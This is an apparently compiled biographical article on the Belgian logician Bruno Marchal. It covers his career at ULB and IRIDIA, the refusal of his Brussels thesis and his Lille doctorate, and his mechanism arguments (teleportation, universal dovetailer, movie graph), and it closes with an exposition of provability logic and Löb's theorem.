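# Bruno Marchal: career of a Belgian logician at IRIDIA, Université libre de Bruxelles

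## Training and early jobs, as told in Marchal's memoir

Bruno Marchal, a Belgian logician born about 1955, has spent most of his working life studying what follows if a person is a digital machine. He calls this old hypothesis mechanism and draws an unusual conclusion from it. If mechanism is true, he argues, physics cannot be the basic science, and its laws must follow from a theory of machines and of what machines can know about themselves.

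Marchal studied mathematics at the Université libre de Bruxelles (ULB) from 1973 to 1977, taught in Brussels schools, did civilian service at the university from 1982 to 1984, and then wrote software for protein research. In January 1987 he joined IRIDIA, ULB's artificial intelligence laboratory. ULB refused the thesis he submitted in 1995, and he earned his doctorate at Lille in June 1998. He describes himself on his IRIDIA home page, which dates from 2007 or later, as a research fellow working on the foundations of the cognitive and physical sciences and on the mind-body problem.

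A question behind Marchal's career is whether an amoeba survives when it splits into two amoebas, each as good as the original. He treats this as the same question as whether a person would survive if a device scanned them, destroyed the original and built an exact copy somewhere else. He traces the question to a talk on microbes that he gave at a Brussels school in 1963, when he was eight.

The account of how a schoolboy's question became a research programme comes almost entirely from Marchal's memoir, *The Amoeba's Secret* (English edition 2023), which he signed in Brussels on 19 May 2000. It is a first-hand account, but it gives only his side of a quarrel, and one of its stated purposes is to explain why a Brussels researcher had to defend his thesis in France. By 2000, 37 years had passed since the microbe talk and 23 since the end of his studies. Some of the book does draw on older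 documents, namely a notebook with a summary of the talk, a diary of 1980, and the diaries of 1981 to 1986, which he found only after drafting the chapter on those years. He added a note on what he read in them, although it complicates his story, so he is probably not smoothing over everything. In the mid-1980s he still saw his own thought experiments as a problem for mechanism, and he turned them into an argument about physics only in the 1986 diary.

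### The amoeba and the little red book

The 1963 summary already contains the argument that if an amoeba lives two days, it lives for ever. (Marchal rounds the interval between divisions down to one day; the common amoeba takes about fifty hours.) Each division is just like the next, so an amoeba that survives one survives them all. He then looked for a proof that it does survive one. One attempt, the "Principle of the Inspector", held that there is no murder without a corpse, so nothing dies when an amoeba divides, because no body is left behind. The principle failed because a hydra that digests an amoeba leaves no body behind either.

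The symmetry of the amoeba's division stayed with Marchal. The two resulting amoebas are identical, and each has an equal claim to be the original. He reasoned that even if the original did survive, it could never prove this to anyone, including the other amoeba.

In his teens, the question became what living things are made of. James Watson's *Molecular Biology of the Gene* described a cell that copies itself by means of a code. Since the code persists while the molecules are replaced, an amoeba's identity would lie in its form and not in its matter. But Linus Pauling's *General Chemistry* explained the molecules by equations over continuous quantities, and quantum mechanics describes even a single atom by a function that extends to infinity. If copying depends on all that, perhaps the universe around the amoeba copies it, and the amoeba does not copy itself. Marchal writes that he asked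 himself practically every day whether to study biology or chemistry.

In 1971, on a school trip to London, Marchal visited Foyles bookshop and found *Gödel's Proof* (1958), a short popular account by Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman. The book seems to have inspired more than one young reader. *Philosophical Mathematics* (2024) describes an eleven-year-old who came across it in a New York library the year it was published and began "a life-long quest".

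Marchal learned from the book how something could reproduce itself without chemistry. If a device D turns A into AA and B into BB, then D applied to D, written DD, produces DD. This requires only substitution. The logician Kurt Gödel used a similar trick in arithmetic. He coded formulas as numbers and built a sentence that amounts to "theory T does not prove this sentence". If T is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation, then T does not prove the sentence, so the sentence is true.

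Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, extends this result. A theory T with enough arithmetic can reproduce the reasoning just given, so it can prove "if T is consistent, then this sentence holds". If T could also prove its own consistency, it could prove the sentence, which no consistent T can do. Hence no consistent theory can prove its own consistency if it has enough arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms.

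This settled Marchal's choice of subject, and he decided to become a mathematician and specialise in logic. He had found what he calls "a totally new kind of amoeba", one made of symbols, which, like a pond amoeba, could not establish a certain truth about itself. He thought physics and chemistry might even depend on such abstract creatures, rather than the reverse.

The parallel he drew between "I survived", "I am conscious" and "I am consistent" is suggestive but loose. Neither amoeba can establish that it survived, because the other has an equal claim, whereas Gödel's theorem concerns a single theory, and a stronger theory can often prove that theory's consistency. Marchal also likes to put the theorem in terms of honesty (an honest machine cannot assert that it is honest), which conflates consistency with truthfulness, since a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. He concedes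 that he did not grasp all this on first reading. In 1971 he had not heard of Church's thesis, and he thought of a computer as something like a large refrigerator in a bank.

### Mathematics at ULB, 1973–77

Marchal gives 1973 to 1977 as his student years, but he also says he entered the second-last year of school in 1970, which would put the start of university in 1972, so either a date is wrong or a year is missing. While still at school, he had been a visitor at ULB's molecular biology laboratory, where he met René Thomas, who ran its work on the genetics of bacteria and viruses. Thomas applied logic to genes, treating each gene as a switch that is on or off according to the state of other genes, and a network of genes as a set of logical equations. As a student, Marchal discussed the "logic" of the lambda phage, a virus that infects bacteria, with Thomas and Thomas's student Jean Richelle.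 Marchal and a friend had studied a 1957 book on the limits of formal systems by the Louvain philosopher Jean Ladrière, who invited Marchal to present Thomas's work at Louvain.

Marchal writes that a professor, whom he does not name, told him early on to forget Gödel's theorem because it was "a finished story". The same professor later supervised his final dissertation.

For that dissertation, Thomas proposed a study of how systems described by logical equations relate to systems described by differential equations, a mathematical version of Marchal's old conflict between biology and chemistry. Marchal privately preferred to ask whether the logical equations that Thomas got the bacterium *Escherichia coli* to carry out could compute everything a computer can. If so, one could regard a bacterium as a small computer. He writes that the supervisor first agreed to a joint project with Thomas,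 then changed his mind and offered two topics in pure set theory. The finished dissertation was a summary of a published article, plus a short original section that Marchal says he managed to keep in "for better or worse".

The supervisor gave it 15, presumably out of 20, as is usual in Belgium. Marchal writes that this mark ruled out national research grants, and that when he asked whether the original part contained errors, he was told only that the mark could no longer change. Grants abroad required a letter of recommendation, and he did not dare ask Thomas for one. He only began to regard the supervision as psychological harassment in 2000, the year he was writing the book.

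It is hard to say how much of this to accept, because the supervisor's version, the dissertation and the rules of the grants are all missing. A 15 is a decent mark, but quite plausibly too low for a competitive research grant. Marchal also mentions in passing that he followed the logic courses at the expense of his other subjects and twice forgot to sit the probability exam, which may have counted against him too. The safer reading is that he left ULB in 1977 with a degree, no grant and no wish to continue in logic.

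### Schoolteacher, home computer, Church's thesis

For the next several years Marchal taught mathematics in schools and institutes around Brussels. He kept a desk at the university, in the physicist François Englert's quantum cosmology group. He also did some work for Ducamp, a professor of mathematics and psychology with an early interest in artificial intelligence, and this work gave him an account on ULB's computer. In 1978 he wrote what he calls a "mini thesis" on Bell's inequalities, which are used to test quantum mechanics against more commonsense pictures of the world. By 1980 he was asking friends at a café whether they would travel by a machine that scans travellers, destroys them and rebuilds them elsewhere, and recording their answers in his diary.

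In the early 1980s, a friend of Marchal's bought a TRS-80 home computer, and then Marchal bought one himself. He writes that he understood Church's thesis and the universal machine only then.

A universal machine can imitate every other machine when given its description. Alan Turing defined such a machine in 1936, and an ordinary computer would be one if its memory were unlimited. Church's thesis, named after the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step method can compute. In the version Marchal prefers, all universal systems can imitate one another, so it does not matter which of them one studies.

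Church's student Stephen Kleene at first thought he could refute this, and Marchal dwells on the attempt because its failure is instructive. Suppose some formal system yields a list *f*₀, *f*₁, *f*₂, … of all computable functions, and let *g*(*n*) = *f*ₙ(*n*) + 1. Anyone can compute *g* by finding the *n*th function, applying it to *n* and adding one. If the list is complete, *g* must be on it, say at place *k*, so *g*(*k*) = *f*ₖ(*k*). But by definition *g*(*k*) = *f*ₖ(*k*) + 1, which gives 0 = 1. Apparently, then, every such list omits a computable function.

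It does not, because the program for *g* can be on the list. When that program runs on the number *k*, it never stops, so *g* has no value there and no contradiction arises. The list must therefore contain programs that run forever on some inputs, and no program can pick out exactly the ones that finish on every input. If one could, Kleene's argument would apply to the shorter list and yield 0 = 1. Universality thus comes with a built-in limit on self-knowledge, which is what Marchal had first liked about Gödel's theorem. Gödel remarked in 1946 that, "by a kind of miracle", computability does not depend on the choice of formal system, while provability does.

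With Church's thesis in hand Marchal could say what mechanism is. The wording in the memoir follows a talk of April 2000, so it is the mature version and not that of the TRS-80 years. It has three parts, and together they make up what he calls "comp", short for computationalism:

- **Mechanism proper.** There is some level of detail at which a digital copy could replace a person's brain and body, and the person would survive.
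- **Church's thesis**, as above.
- **Arithmetical realism.** Statements about whole numbers are true or false independently of anyone's knowledge. Seventeen was prime before anybody checked.

Much depends on the level of detail at which the brain is replaced. Marchal compares this to replacing parts of a book. Exchanging chapter 4 of Proust for chapter 4 of *Alice in Wonderland* changes the contents, but replacing each letter of Proust with the same letter does not. The objection that a transplanted brain would bring its former owner along is therefore right about coarse replacement, but it doesn't count against fine replacement. Comp requires only that a fine enough level exists. Nobody can know for certain which level that is, so a person who accepts the operation is making a bet.

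Marchal insists that he is only working out the consequences of the bet, not defending it. This makes his position harder to attack than it may look, since a reader who dislikes the conclusion about physics can reject mechanism instead. It also means that the amoeba story is not evidence that mechanism is true.

### Civilian service and protein software, 1982–87

The TRS-80 was also useful for teaching. At the Athénée Maïmonide, a Jewish school in Brussels, Marchal persuaded the principal to start computer classes, and a school fair and gifts from parents paid for five Apple IIs. Such classes were still fairly new in Belgium. According to Streven's *Informatica en computer in het onderwijs* (1984), discussion of computers in education had gone further in West Germany, Britain and the Netherlands, and 40 per cent of West German schools had computer hardware by the end of 1982.

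From 1982 to 1984 Marchal did civilian service in ULB's algebra department instead of military service. His task was to teach computing to more or less anyone, from children to professors. Georges Papy, the professor who suggested the service, had a national reputation in teaching. Van Achter's *Over modernisering van het rekenen in het basisonderwijs* describes how Belgium rebuilt its school mathematics on set theory along Papy's lines, with the new programme becoming the only official one for the first year of general secondary school in September 1968.

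At this point there is something to set beside the memoir. Marchal's publication list has three papers from before the IRIDIA years:

| Year | Paper | Where | What it bears out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | "L'elaboratore e' un grafo" | An Italian journal on mathematics and science teaching, 16 pages | The lecture at Arlon |
| 1984 | "De Logotaal" | *Wiskunde en Onderwijs*, 14 pages | Work on the Logo language |
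| 1985 | "A semantical approach to protein structure prediction", with R. Kennes, M. Bardiaux and S. Wodak | *Journal of Molecular Graphics*, 2 pages | The job in Wodak's unit |

The list is Marchal's own, so it is not independent evidence. But it gives volume and page numbers that a reader can check in a good library, and for 1985 it names three other people who would know whether it is accurate.

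The Italian paper closely matches the memoir. Marchal writes that during his service he gave an eight-hour lecture titled "Computers are graphs" at Arlon, in southern Belgium, with simultaneous translation into Italian, and that the paper grew out of it. He also calls the paper the ancestor of his movie graph argument, a later thought experiment about consciousness and physical activity. The title alone is weak evidence for that, but he has better evidence in a 1984 diary in which he says he described the paradox.

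*LOGO* (1984) describes Logo as both an interactive programming language for young children and Seymour Papert's philosophy of teaching, in which children build knowledge for themselves. Marchal does not mention the paper in his memoir's account of this period, but he recalls that he had written his own version of Logo for the TRS-80 and taught it to pupils at home.

After his service, Marchal taught courses at ULB on artificial intelligence and on the programming languages LISP, in which a program is a set of functions applied to one another, and PROLOG, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for what follows from them. He writes that the students liked the courses but the computer science staff did not. At the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), ULB's Dutch-speaking sister university, Luc Steels had come back from MIT with money and machines for artificial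 intelligence. Marchal gave seminars there, in Dutch, on the "introspective capacity" of universal machines. He says that an offer of a research assistantship fell through because the head of the faculty objected to his French accent. The paper discussed above is in Dutch, which makes it more believable that he could work in the language, but it is not evidence about his accent or what the faculty head said.

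His next employer was Plant Genetic Systems, a biotechnology company in Ghent that had invested in a research unit at ULB under the biochemist Shoshana Wodak. A later paper by Wodak, Pontius and colleagues, *Procedures for Assessing the Quality of X–Ray Structures of Macromolecules*, independently confirms that the unit existed, since it gives the unit's name and ULB address. One of its co-authors is a Jean Richelle, very likely the student of Thomas with whom Marchal had talked about the lambda phage. Marchal says he wrote a PROLOG interpreter in LISP in fifteen days, then spent a year with an engineer, Michel Bardiaux (the memoir has "Bardinaux"), translating it into ADA and speeding it up so that it could automate simple reasoning about protein structure. The 1985 paper's co-authors and subject fit this account, but the paper is only two pages long and doesn't show how well the software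 worked.

None of the three papers has a title about Gödel, survival or the mind, and such titles first appear in the publication list in 1988. The claim that the central ideas go back to 1963 and 1971 therefore rests on the memoir and the private papers Marchal quotes in it, but the evidence for his jobs is stronger.

The protein work brought Marchal back to logic. He had begun a program called ANIMA, inspired by the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro's work on automatic debugging, which was to learn by correcting descriptions of itself at several levels. This again involved self-reference, and to make progress he needed the mathematics he had avoided since 1977. In 1986 he bought George Boolos's *The Unprovability of Consistency* and Craig Smoryński's *Self-Reference and Modal Logic*, two books on the modal logic of provability, which treats "it is provable that" as an operator with its own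 laws. But the company wanted results it could use soon. Marchal gave up ANIMA, turned down a consulting job with Bardiaux, and in January 1987 moved to IRIDIA, which was a few months old and needed a modal logician.

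## The refused Brussels thesis and the Lille doctorate

Philippe Smets, the founder of IRIDIA, was a doctor and medical statistician who had come to doubt that probability was the right tool for automatic diagnosis. He preferred "belief functions", which measure how far the evidence supports a claim without assigning the remaining weight to its negation. He wanted a logician to formalise parts of this theory, and he told Marchal to apply at once for a "Verhofstadt project", a national grant known by the name of a Flemish minister. The grant paid for two years, perhaps four, of fundamental research in artificial intelligence, and Belgium would fund only 36 such projects. Marchal, who had never before had money for fundamental research, started in January 1987.

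Marchal taught modal logic at IRIDIA, and after a year of discussion he and Smets agreed that a modal logic called KD captures part of the theory of belief functions. Marchal also told Smets that he might have an original result, that if people are machines, there is no universe, only the appearance of one. He said the result was either false or revolutionary. He gave a seminar on it, and the discussion went on into the night. Smets was very sceptical of the result but thought it could make a thesis. Paul Gochet, professor of logic at Liège, urged Marchal to send a paper to a cognitive science congress in Toulouse, which accepted it.

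Marchal wanted to submit the thesis anywhere but Brussels, and Smets thought this paranoid. Between 1989 and 1992 Marchal wrote about 300 pages under the title "Conscience et Mécanisme" (Consciousness and Mechanism). By the end of 1994 he had 750. He had improved the chapter on dreams and the analysis of Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", traced his predecessors' arguments about Gödel and machines, and added LISP programs to illustrate the technical ideas. Smets then told him the thesis was finished. When Marchal proposed Louvain, Smets replied that this would be a slap in the face for ULB.

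### The refusal

Marchal submitted the thesis at ULB in early 1995. The head of the mathematics department suggested that, as a courtesy, he ask the professor he calls X to be the official sponsor. X had supervised Marchal's final dissertation in the 1970s. He took a copy of the thesis and declined by email four days later. Another professor, Y, refused to take a copy, explaining that X had called the thesis no good.

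Smets then proposed about fifteen people for the panel, about ten from ULB and five from elsewhere. Months of argument followed. X and Y asked to join the panel, and Marchal received what he took for official notice that the university had accepted the thesis and only had to fix a date for the defence. On 26 September 1995 a secretary read him the panel members' names over the telephone. The department head would preside, with X as sponsor and Y, Smets and three others from ULB as members, none of the three from Smets's list. The next day she rang again to say that Y would preside instead.

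Smets went to the meeting hoping to enlarge the panel, but came back with the news that it had judged the thesis unacceptable, with no right of appeal. The panel had not heard Marchal, although by his account ULB normally heard a candidate at least once in private. Marchal received a one-page report three weeks later.

Marchal's description of that page is slightly inconsistent. He writes that it held the title, the word "unacceptable" and little else, and then that its message was that the experts found everything correct but nothing original. No copy of the report has turned up, nor any account by someone else involved, so Marchal is the only source for the motives he ascribes to X and Y.

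The outcome is better supported. In *Conscience et Mecanisme* (2004), a message to a public mailing list, Marchal said that nobody had defended or attacked the Brussels thesis. On his website he puts "thesis" in quotation marks when he means the Brussels one. He dates it 1994 there and 1995 in the message, which is consistent with finishing it in 1994 and submitting it in 1995.

In the 2004 message, Marchal describes the Lille thesis as basically a concise version of the last two of the Brussels thesis's nine main sections. Lille therefore gave a doctorate for material that the Brussels panel already had. If the report did deny that there was anything original in it, the report looks wrong. But the panel need not have acted in bad faith. The most original part came at the end of 750 pages, after seven sections on consciousness. Tired readers could easily have missed it, and a hearing would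 have been the obvious remedy.

### Lille

Gochet and Jean-Paul Delahaye, a computer scientist at Lille, both offered to supervise a new attempt. Marchal chose Delahaye, who pressed him to be as clear as possible and to put the most surprising result first. Lille first required a diploma of advanced studies in computer science, which took two years. Marchal defended "Calculabilité, Physique et Cognition" (Computability, Physics and Cognition) on 2 June 1998. Delahaye saw many Belgian number plates in the car park and asked whether opponents had come, but the visitors were mostly Marchal's friends.

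Gochet asked six questions, and the chair praised the presentation. Marchal does not name the chair, and the full jury remains unknown.

Five months before the defence, Delahaye devoted his column in the French magazine Pour la Science (1998) to Marchal's ideas. He complained that universities more readily accept research on narrow, dull subjects than research that explores hypotheses some people find unpleasant. He did not mention ULB or disclose that he was supervising Marchal, so the column is partly advocacy. It is still a clear early account of the argument by someone other than Marchal, and Delahaye questioned parts of it.

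### From the teleporter to the dovetailer

The main argument of the thesis is now known as the Universal Dovetailer Argument, or UDA. It starts from comp, the hypothesis that a person would survive replacement by a digital copy made at a fine enough level. Someone who accepts this should also accept that a person can travel to the Moon by teleporter and expect to arrive there. A machine scans the traveller on Earth, destroys the body and sends the description to the Moon, where another machine builds a copy.

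If the signal goes to both the Moon and Mars, an observer will find a traveller in each place. Suppose the traveller carries a notebook, which the machines also copy, and writes down the place of arrival. One notebook will contain only "Moon" and the other only "Mars". Before leaving, the traveller has no reason to favour either destination, so each gets a probability of 1/2. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy. It arises even if the traveller knows exactly what the machines will do, and Delahaye points out that no hidden physical variable could remove it.

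Marchal argues that the traveller cannot be certain where he will find himself, even though both arrivals will happen, because only an outside observer sees both. Anyone who predicted "I shall find myself in both places" would open the notebook and find the prediction wrong, both on the Moon and on Mars.

If a third machine secretly picks up the signal and builds a copy on Saturn, the shares fall to 1/3 each. Delahaye then imagines a machine that stores the signal and builds a new copy every hour forever. The traveller's chances of becoming copy 1,432 or copy 323,846,264,338 can no longer be equal shares, because the probabilities for all the copies must add up to one. If every copy has the same probability above zero, the total is infinite, and if every copy has probability zero, the total is zero.

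Delahaye concludes that one can no longer speak of probability. That is too strong, since unequal shares such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to one. But any such choice is hard to justify, because the copies all start in the same state and the early ones feel no different from the later ones.

A delay before reconstruction makes no difference. Marchal imagines a traveller from Brussels whose description sits in a computer in Marseille for a year before a machine rebuilds the body in a windowless booth. The traveller's notebook entry is the same as it would be without the delay. So delaying the Mars signal in the earlier case by a year does not change the odds. It also does not matter whether the scanner destroys the original, because staying in Brussels while a copy appears in Lille is like being destroyed and rebuilt in Brussels with no delay. A copy that wakes up inside a good enough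 computer simulation of Mars cannot tell it from the real planet, so that possibility counts as well.

A single computer program could produce all these copies. Marchal's universal dovetailer generates every possible program, in order of length, and runs them all. Because program 1 may never stop, the dovetailer starts program 2 without waiting for it to finish. It runs program 1 for a second, then programs 1 and 2 for a second each, then programs 1, 2 and 3, and so on. Delahaye writes this schedule as 1 12 123 1234.

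After *n* rounds, the dovetailer has run for *n*(*n* + 1)/2 seconds, and each program *k* that has started has received *n* − *k* + 1 of them. After 100 rounds, program 3 has run for 98 of the 5,050 seconds. The millionth program starts only after nearly 16,000 years, but given enough time it too will run for any number of seconds. Marchal has written such dovetailers, but, as Delahaye says, anyone who runs one has to stop it before anything interesting happens.

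If a person is a digital machine, some program goes through the states of that person's brain. A dovetailer that ran forever would reach those states in one-second slices, and the person could not notice the gaps between them. It would reach them infinitely often, since infinitely many programs carry out the same computation. Marchal asks his readers to suppose that such a dovetailer is running somewhere in the universe and that they are about to drop a pencil.

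Ordinarily the person would expect the pencil to fall, because pencils do, or because of gravity. But under comp they are like the traveller on Earth, with copies in infinitely many computations. In some of these the pencil falls, and in others it rises and turns into a flying pig. Since place, delay and simulation make no difference, a correct prediction has to weigh all the computations that pass through the person's present state. If pencils reliably fall, it must be because the computations in which they fall outweigh the others.

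The laws of physics then describe what a machine should expect to observe, given all the computations that continue its present state. Marchal calls this the reversal, because it derives physics from the psychology of machines rather than the other way round. Marchal (2005) summed it up for a seminar at IRIDIA in *Theoretical computer science and the natural sciences*, writing that under the digital version of mechanism, physics follows from pure mathematical computer science "without any physical ontological commitment".

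Marchal presents the UDA as an argument that physics must come from machine psychology, not as an account of how it does. The argument does not supply the weighting of computations, or measure in mathematical terms, and the endless copies suggest how hard that is to find. If the right measure made flying pigs as common as falling pencils, everyday experience would refute comp. Marchal finds it encouraging that quantum mechanics also has indeterminacy and a form of non-locality, and a chapter of the thesis uses modal logic to look for closer links.

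### The assumption Delahaye found

Delahaye thought the consequences of the dovetailer were much stranger than mechanism itself, so he looked for an unstated assumption. The one he found was functionalism, the view that a mind depends on the abstract organisation of its parts and not on what they are made of. A program that finds prime numbers does the same calculation on any computer, and functionalists think the same is true of a mind.

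This criticism is weaker than it may seem, because Marchal's own definition of comp, at least in the 2000 version, already includes surviving a "functional" replacement, even in a wholly virtual body. But Delahaye was right to distinguish the two ideas. A patient might accept an artificial brain in a real skull, connected to real nerves, and still doubt that one-second slices of a program in a dovetailer produce any conscious experience. Such a patient accepts mechanism in the everyday sense but need not accept the reversal.

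### The movie graph

A simpler way to avoid the conclusion is to deny that any dovetailer is running, or that the universe is big enough to run one for long. Marchal can reply with Occam's razor. If arithmetical realism is true, all the computations already exist in arithmetic, and if they explain the appearance of a physical universe, there is no need to assume a real one. But this reply depends on a successful derivation of physics, which he does not have. His strictly deductive reply is the movie graph argument.

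Its target is physical supervenience, the thesis that a conscious experience depends on the physical activity that produces it. The argument supposes that comp and physical supervenience are both true and tries to get an absurdity out of them:

1. Take a computer that is having a dream, so that it needs no signals from outside. Picture it as a graph, a network of simple devices that each switch on or off according to the signals they receive from others.
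2. Film the whole network during the dream.
3. Start the same dream again, but let one device fail, and use the film to supply the signals it would have sent. All the others behave as before, so the dreamer should notice nothing.
4. Do the same with a second device, a third and so on, until the film drives them all. Each device still goes through the same physical states, so by physical supervenience the dream continues.
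5. By now, however, the network computes nothing. No device responds to any other, and the film only replays a record.

Anyone who holds both theses must therefore accept that a dream occurs when a film is replayed. Marchal finds this absurd and gives up physical supervenience.

A materialist has a good reply at step 4. The devices go through the same states but no longer affect one another, and consciousness may depend on those effects. Besides, unlike the film, a real computer would have behaved differently if one of its signals had been different.

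The American philosopher Tim Maudlin dealt with this reply in "Computation and Consciousness" (1989). He imagined a machine that goes through one fixed run with very little activity, and added spare machinery that would take over if anything went differently. Nothing does, so the spare parts never move, but they restore all the correct responses to what might have happened. A materialist who says consciousness requires those responses must say that the machine's consciousness depends on parts that do nothing. Some may accept this, but it is awkward for anyone who believes in physical supervenience.

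Marchal's Toulouse paper, "Informatique théorique et philosophie de l'esprit", came out in 1988, a year before Maudlin's, and he dates the idea to 1984. He says the two of them worked independently. Maudlin kept materialism and rejected computationalism, while Marchal did the opposite. The argument is only a case against holding both, so it cannot settle which one to reject. Marchal thinks Maudlin missed the reversal because he did not notice that the argument works at any level of replacement. He also grants that Maudlin's presentation is better in some ways, and that by 2000 he was no longer satisfied with his own.

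Delahaye gives an easier argument for the same conclusion. The program for prime numbers exists as a mathematical object even if nobody has written it, and a mind might exist in the same way. This is a helpful illustration, but it can't replace the movie graph argument, because one can believe that an unwritten program exists, as a large number does, and still doubt that it has experiences.

Philosophers of mind also disagree about whether a copy would have to include only the brain or part of the person's surroundings as well. Marchal replies that his reasoning does not depend on the answer, as long as a finite digital description is enough. Including some surroundings makes the description longer, but the dovetailer runs every program, so it will reach that one too.

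### The *Le Monde* prize

The Lille thesis also won Marchal a 1998 prize for university research from the newspaper *Le Monde*. Marchal's publication list includes a 1999 article by Catherine Lefrançois whose title mentions a "Le Monde" prize for a thesis defended at Lille. According to ABG's *14th 'Le Monde' Awards for Research*, the magazine *Le Monde de l'éducation* founded the prize in 1997.

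It is less clear what Marchal gained from the prize. In the memoir, he says that he and the other winners were delighted that Grasset would publish their theses. Edgar Morin, who chaired the selection panel, urged them to give a personal account of their work, which is why Marchal decided to tell the whole story. But on *G, G\*, S4Grz, Z, …*, an undated page of IRIDIA's website, he wrote beside the prize, "Je l'attends toujours !" (I am still waiting for it). Grammatically, "it" refers to the prize, though he may have meant the book.

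There is no sign that the book appeared. The publication list, which runs to 2007, includes no Grasset edition of the thesis and marks the memoir as forthcoming. In his 2004 message, Marchal wrote that he had finished the memoir in 2001, that it should have come out since, and that nobody had explained the delay.

For the 2015 edition, Le Monde offered to publish the theses of winners in the humanities and social sciences, but offered winners in the sciences only a summary in *Pour la Science* and in a book. Marchal's doctorate was in computer science, so under those terms he would not have had a book of his own. The terms may have been different in 1998, as his memory of Grasset suggests.

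## Papers, talks and teaching from 1987 onward

The Lille thesis became a book, though not with Grasset. *The theology of numbers* (Marchal, 2015), the abstract of a seminar at IRIDIA, cites a 2010 edition and links to it on Amazon. By then Marchal had published the main ideas several times, mostly in short papers in philosophy, artificial life and biophysics.

The table below lists the main items. Up to 2007, it follows Marchal's own list. *East-West paths to unconventional computing*, a 2017 article by twenty researchers including Adamatzky, Akl and Marchal, cites the 2012 and 2013 articles.

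| Type | Year | Title | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 1990 | "Des fondements théoriques pour l'intelligence artificielle …" (on the foundations of AI and the philosophy of mind) | *Revue Internationale de Philosophie*, 14 pages |
| Journal article | 2001 | "Computation, Consciousness and the Quantum" | *Teorie & Modelli*, 15 pages |
| Journal article | 2005 | "Theoretical computer science and the natural sciences" | *Physics of Life Reviews*, 39 pages |
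| Journal article | 2012 | "La machine mystique" | *Logique et Analyse*, 19 pages |
| Journal article | 2013 | "The computationalist reformulation of the mind-body problem" | *Progress in Biophysics and Molecular Biology*, 14 pages |
| Journal article | 2015 | "The Universal Numbers. From Biology to Physics" | The same journal, 14 pages |
| Conference paper | 1991 | "Mechanism and Personal Identity" | Proceedings of WOCFAI 91, Paris |
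| Conference paper | 1992 | "Amoeba, Planaria, and Dreaming Machines" | Proceedings of a 1991 conference on artificial life, MIT Press |
| Conference paper | 2007 | "A Purely Arithmetical, yet Empirically Falsifiable, Interpretation of Plotinus' Theory of Matter" | Computation and Logic in the Real World, Siena |
| Invited talk | 2004 | "The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations" | SANE 2004 |
| Report | 1994 | "Conscience et Mécanisme" | IRIDIA |
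| Reports | 1997, 2004 | Two papers on mechanism | A cognitive science study group in Paris |

ULB's repository lists the last journal article, Marchal (2015), as peer-reviewed. Six journal articles in 25 years is a small output. The list contains only the Brussels thesis between 1992 and 1997, when he finished that thesis, lost it and started again at Lille.

The first IRIDIA publication that came out of his teaching is "Modal Logic" (1988), a nine-page chapter in a book that Smets co-edited. Modal logic adds to ordinary logic a box, □p, for "p is necessary", and a diamond, ◇p, for "p is possible", which is short for ¬□¬p. KD, the logic that Marchal and Smets settled on, has two characteristic axioms:

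- **K:** □(p→q)→(□p→□q)
- **D:** □p→◇p

For belief functions, one can read □p as "the evidence fully supports p". K then means that evidence that fully supports some claims also fully supports whatever follows from them, and D means that evidence cannot fully support both a claim and its negation. KD leaves out □p→p because a fully supported claim can be false.

"Amoeba, Planaria, and Dreaming Machines" returned to the schoolboy's question. As Marchal (2015), in *The mathematical theory of self-reproduction*, explains, it builds on a theorem of Kleene's, which extends the trick by which DD produces DD. Let D take any program A and apply some transformation T to a description of AA. Then DD applies T to a description of DD, which is itself. If T just prints the description, the program copies itself like an amoeba. Other choices of T make it produce something different from itself, and the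 paper uses this to model how an organism's parts come to differ. (A planarian is a flatworm that can regrow its whole body from a fragment.)

### Löb's theorem and the guardian angel

Marchal uses provability logic to try to work out the physics that the UDA requires but does not supply. He takes a machine that proves theorems of arithmetic and reads □p as "the machine proves p". Gödel's coding makes □p itself a statement of arithmetic, so the machine can prove things about its own proofs. Marchal calls this interviewing the machine.

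The central result is a theorem that the Dutch logician M. H. Löb published in 1955. A machine that proves □p→p ("if the machine proves p, then p is true") also proves p. Written as an axiom, this is □(□p→p)→□p.

It looks like wishful thinking. Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, explains it with a story in the style of the logician Raymond Smullyan. On a certain island, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. A nervous student goes there before his exams. His teacher has told him that if he believes he will pass, he will, and he trusts his teacher, but he does not believe he will pass. A priestess on the island tells him: "If you ever believe I am a knight, then you will pass." He reasons as follows:

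1. Suppose I come to believe that she is a knight. Then I will believe what she said.
2. I will also be aware that I believe she is a knight, so I will conclude that I am going to pass.
3. My teacher says that if I believe this, I will pass.
4. So if I believe she is a knight, I will pass. But that is what she told me, so she is a knight.

He now believes that she is a knight, so he believes that he will pass. If the teacher was right, he does.

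The argument also works in arithmetic, without the island. For any p, Gödel's methods give a sentence *k* that is equivalent to "if the machine proves *k*, then p". A machine that proves □p→p can follow the student's steps, with proof in place of belief, and prove p.

If p is ⊥, a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □⊥→⊥ means that the machine does not prove a contradiction, that is, that it is consistent. By Löb's theorem, a machine that proves this also proves ⊥. So a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

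The logic G consists of K, Löb's axiom and two rules, modus ponens (from A and A→B, infer B) and necessitation (from A, infer □A). The logic G* consists of all the theorems of G, □A→A for every A, and modus ponens, without necessitation. In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that the theorems of G are exactly the general laws of provability that a sound machine can prove about itself, and that the theorems of G* are exactly the laws that are true of it.

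Consistency (□⊥→⊥) is a theorem of G* because it is one of the added axioms. It cannot be a theorem of G, because necessitation would then give □(□⊥→⊥), Löb's axiom would give □⊥, and modus ponens would give ⊥. G* has to drop necessitation for the same reason.

Marchal calls G* the machine's "guardian angel" because it contains truths about the machine that the machine cannot prove. Both logics are decidable, and IRIDIA's website hosts his programs from the 1994 report for testing formulas. The programs return NIL for a theorem and a counterexample for anything else.

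### Knowing and observing

Provability is more like belief than knowledge. Nobody can know something false, but a machine cannot in general prove that what it proves is true (□p→p). Marchal therefore follows Plato's *Theaetetus*, where knowledge is true opinion, and defines knowing p as □p∧p, "provable and true". He makes two more variants by adding ◇p, which means that p is consistent with what the machine proves.

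| Formula | Marchal's reading | Its logic | With Σ1 sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| □p∧p | Knowing p | S4Grz | S4Grz1 |
| □p∧◇p | Observing p, or betting on it | Z and Z* | Z1 and Z1* |
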